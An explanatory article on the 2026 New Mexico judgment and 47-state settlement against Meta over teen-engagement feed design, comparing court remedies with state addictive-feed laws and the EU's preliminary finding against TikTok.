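In a May 2020 presentation, Meta's researchers described approval and acceptance as huge rewards for teenagers. One diagram linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent. In August 2022, staff reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used the app at hours that probably reduced their sleep. Witnesses described a 2018 internal report in which staff called autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications "addictive-like".

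A June 2023 presentation included the line "Teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms." Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had earlier analysed Twitter's algorithm, testified for the state that Meta could instead ask users more often what they truly value, rely less on signals that reflect impulse, and measure value over longer periods. He had found that Meta commonly ran very short experiments.

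These documents are good evidence of what Meta's staff knew and believed, but weaker evidence of what the feed did to teenagers. The 18.3% figure describes a pattern of behaviour, not a diagnosis, and can't show how many of those teenagers would have behaved differently with another feed. The state's lawyers also chose which documents to present, much as companies choose which of their experiments to publish, although Meta could respond with documents of its own.

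Some of the worst findings concerned harm to other people rather than temptation. In an internal test in June 2019, Meta's staff found that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to accounts it classed as groomers. Engagement-based recommendations can accurately match what a user is interested in and still do terrible harm to someone else. Asking users what they would prefer on reflection would not prevent that harm.

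### How the judge weighed the science

New Mexico's case had two stages. In March, a jury decided that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, $375 million in total. The judge had told jurors to count people under 18 who would not have used the platforms if they had been properly informed of the risks. The verdict is therefore mainly about what Meta told the public.

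In May, Biedscheid heard the second stage without a jury. He had to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. He concluded that it had, and that Meta's platforms were a substantial contributing cause of a mental health crisis among the state's young people.

Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, gave the most precise figures. Using a 2023 survey of New Mexico students and the medical literature, Ward estimated that 21% of those aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. The figure was 26% for young people with symptoms of depression. Ward also estimated that one in ten of the whole age group had a concern they would not otherwise have had. The 21% and the one in ten imply that roughly half of the age group had a concern of some kind, so the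 category is broad.

Epidemiologists call such a figure an attributable fraction. The standard formula is

attributable fraction = p(R − 1) / [1 + p(R − 1)]

where *p* is the share of people exposed and *R* is how many times as likely they are to have the problem as people who are not exposed. If 80% of teenagers were heavy users and heavy users were a third more likely to have a problem, the fraction would be 0.267/1.267, or 21%. (These inputs are invented.) The formula gives the same answer if unhappy teenagers turn to social media for comfort, in which case the apps may have caused none of the problems. Ward adjusted for other factors in the survey, but answers collected at one time cannot show which came first.

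The experiments in which adults gave up Facebook or Instagram suggest smaller effects. If 30% of people score above some threshold for depression, an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations, the larger of the two results, would reduce that to about 27%. That would remove one case in ten, compared with Ward's one in four. The comparison is rough because the adults gave up the apps for only a few weeks, while Ward was estimating the effect of years of use on teenagers.

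Three experts for Meta testified that studies do not definitively show that social media causes mental health problems. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to consider the evidence as a whole, including the testimony of a psychiatrist who treats children in the state. He added that anxiety, depression and lost sleep were a highly probable result of Meta's practices, even without the percentages.

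His legal standard was also lower than a scientific one, since a cause need not be the only cause of a harm. Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, report Meta's objection that the state's young people also use other platforms. Biedscheid accepted this as a reason to reduce the payment, but not as a defence. A court can reasonably hold a company responsible on that basis, but its decision doesn't settle how large the effect is or which feature produces it.

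### What New Mexico's court ordered and refused

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million for treatment, screening and prevention. He also ordered it to change Instagram and Facebook for users in New Mexico for five years. The table lists the changes that affect how people under 18 use the feed.

| Feature | Decision |
|---|---|
| Push notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays in the school year, except messages from connections and urgent alerts |
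| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Time | At most 90 hours a month on the two apps together |
| Recommended accounts | No recommending a minor's account to an adult who isn't already connected to it |
| Information | A daily screen for a new user's first 30 days, on subjects such as "rabbit holes" and how to reset the algorithm |
| Autoplay | No change |
| Endless scroll | No change |
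| Ranking and recommendation of posts | No change |

The First Judicial District Court did not order Meta to change the main parts of the feed, although Judge Biedscheid agreed that autoplay, endless scroll and recommendations help make the apps very hard for many people to stop using. He reasoned that only Meta was before the court, and that removing features its competitors kept could damage its business unreasonably. He also thought that changing how the apps present posts might violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, or Section 230, a 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Finally, he considered the state's requests about the algorithm "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable".

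That last reason makes a scientific problem a legal one too. There is no agreed way to check whether a ranking serves what teenagers want on reflection, so a judge who ordered Meta to build one that does could not tell whether it had complied, though anyone with the logs can check whether a teenager exceeded 90 hours. A judge could also have checked compliance with an order to make a chronological feed the default, but that order would still have raised the free-speech problem.

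The order could improve the evidence by requiring Meta to keep its data library open to outside researchers. University oversight boards, not Meta, will decide who qualifies and which methods are appropriate. However, this would not let outsiders run experiments on the ranking.

Meta said it would appeal. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). If Meta posts a bond, the five years will not run during the appeal.

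### The trial that ended in a settlement

A larger case against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. State attorneys general accused the company of designing features that encouraged excessive use by children, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13. The trial was due to last until early October, but the two sides settled after about a week, TechSpot reports. The judge entered the agreement as a binding judgment on 26 August, according to PPC Land.

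Meta's agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and is worth up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion. By default, Meta will limit teenagers to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can extend the two hours. The agreement also limits features such as like counts, and an independent auditor will assess how well the measures work, PBS reports.

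The feed itself again changes much less. Rubinowitz, a critic, told Techopedia that the states had gone to trial demanding that Meta remove endless scroll, autoplay and algorithms trained on children's data. He said Meta had in effect paid to keep its system running.

States will receive about 30% of the money only if Meta's rivals YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections, including a one-hour daily limit, and make matching payments, according to PBS and the privacy group EPIC. This gives the states a strong reason to pursue both companies. It also addresses the problem that a platform that restricts itself alone may lose its users' time to others.

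According to EPIC, the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research. Because the case settled, no court decided what that research proved. The settlement sets no precedent and leaves the Los Angeles and New Mexico cases open (Fortune, 2026). Its size reflects the risk Meta saw in continuing, which includes bad publicity and the cost of losing as well as the strength of the evidence.

### Laws that target the feed directly

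Biedscheid thought that rules on endless scroll and autoplay should come from legislatures or government agencies, which can bind a whole industry. California and New York had both passed laws on "addictive feeds" in 2024. Both laws define an addictive feed roughly as one that selects or orders posts using data associated with the user or the user's device, regardless of how hard it is to stop using. Both forbid platforms to provide such a feed to a minor without a parent's consent.

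New York's SAFE for Kids Act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. The attorney general published a draft in September 2025. The law also bans notifications about addictive feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, soon challenged California's law, SB 976. In December 2024 a federal judge blocked the law's limits on notifications but not its restriction on feeds. In September 2025 an appeals court also blocked a rule that hid like counts by default. It left the feed restriction in force but did not decide whether every use of it would be lawful, and it held that individual companies had to raise some of the objections themselves. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own suits that November. Until 1 January 2027, platforms must apply the restrictions only to users they know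 are minors. From then on, they must take reasonable steps to establish users' ages.

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them, so the European Commission doesn't have to prove that a platform made a particular person ill. On 6 February 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed how endless scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations could harm users, including minors and vulnerable adults. It also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night, and that the app's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss.

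The Commission suggested phasing out endless scroll, adding effective breaks and changing the recommender system. TikTok rejected the findings as false. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case so that the company can respond. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Whether design can be separated from speech

Platforms object that choosing and arranging posts is expression, like editing a newspaper, so a state that regulates it is regulating speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court agreed that a platform expresses something when it curates a feed by its own standards for content. But the majority left open whether the same is true of an algorithm that responds only to how users behave.

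A company that ranks posts only by what users will probably click on can't easily argue that the order expresses its own views. A company has a better argument when it overrides those predictions, as YouTube does with flat-Earth videos. Many systems do both, including X's, which combines predicted reactions with weights that the company sets.

Plaintiffs reply that they are suing over design, not content. They argue that a video is the same whether it starts automatically or after a tap, and that a feed can show the same 20 posts whether or not it pauses after them. Kuhl accepted this argument in Los Angeles, as did Biedscheid when he held Meta liable. But when Biedscheid considered remedies, he grouped autoplay and endless scroll with ranking because all three affect how users encounter posts and advertisements.

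The response seems strong for autoplay, where a rule could leave the choice and order of videos untouched. It is weaker for ranking, because any change to the ranking changes which posts people see. A limit on the weight given to replies would not mention politics, but it would change the political content of Democrats' feeds if Epstein and colleagues are right that replies bring them more conservative posts.

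Courts have also disagreed about which features are safe to regulate. Biedscheid considered notifications and like counts the least connected with content, and restricted both. Federal courts had already blocked California's rules on those same two features, while leaving its restriction on personalised feeds in place. Biedscheid was imposing a remedy on a single company, whereas the federal courts were reviewing a general law, but courts have not settled where to draw the line between design and speech.

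### Remedies compared by target

| Target | New Mexico's order | Settlement with 47 states | California and New York laws | Commission's suggestions for TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Unchanged for posts | Largely unchanged | No personalised feed for minors without a parent's consent | Change the recommender system |
| Autoplay and endless scroll | Unchanged | Largely unchanged | No direct ban | Phase out endless scroll |
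| Time | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day, none from midnight to 6 a.m. | California: 1 hour a day on a personalised feed unless a parent changes it | Effective breaks, including at night |
| Age | Under 18 | Under 18 | Under 18 | All users |

The state laws come closest to regulating how feeds use behaviour, but they don't distinguish impulsive signals from reflective ones. A feed that used Meta's interest survey to predict what a teenager would value would probably count as addictive, because the predictions rely on the teenager's data. A feed of whatever was most popular across the platform would not count as addictive, even if it was full of outrage. The laws would remove some bad rankings, but also some of the methods for improving rankings.

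A rule on autoplay has a narrower effect, and the Netflix experiment gives it some support. But that experiment can't show what would happen in a feed where users already swipe from one short video to the next.

Time limits are easy to check and don't depend on what the feed contains, which is probably why both Meta cases ended with them. New Mexico's limit of 90 hours a month averages three hours a day, so it mainly affects the heaviest users. The top 1% of the state's teenage Facebook users spend at least 290 minutes a day on the site, or about 145 hours a month. A limit also treats all minutes alike. Under a two-hour daily limit, a student who spends the two hours on comedy clips can't watch a repair guide that evening.

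Unlike participants in the phone experiment, teenagers do not choose these limits themselves, so their compliance will reveal little about what they want. Many may also turn to other apps, as participants in that experiment did. A 2024 Pew survey that Biedscheid cites found that 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily, 57% used TikTok and 50% used Instagram.

All the American measures depend on knowing who is under 18. Biedscheid called age verification the key to making the platforms safe for adolescents, but concluded that a federal privacy law barred him from making Meta collect personal data from children under 13 to verify their age. He ordered Meta to improve its age estimates and to treat users as minors when it believes they are under 18 but can't estimate a precise age. Meta also has to work out who is in New Mexico (Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards*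 (2026)).

Adults keep the feeds they have under all of these American measures, although the self-control problems in the phone experiment were all adults' problems.
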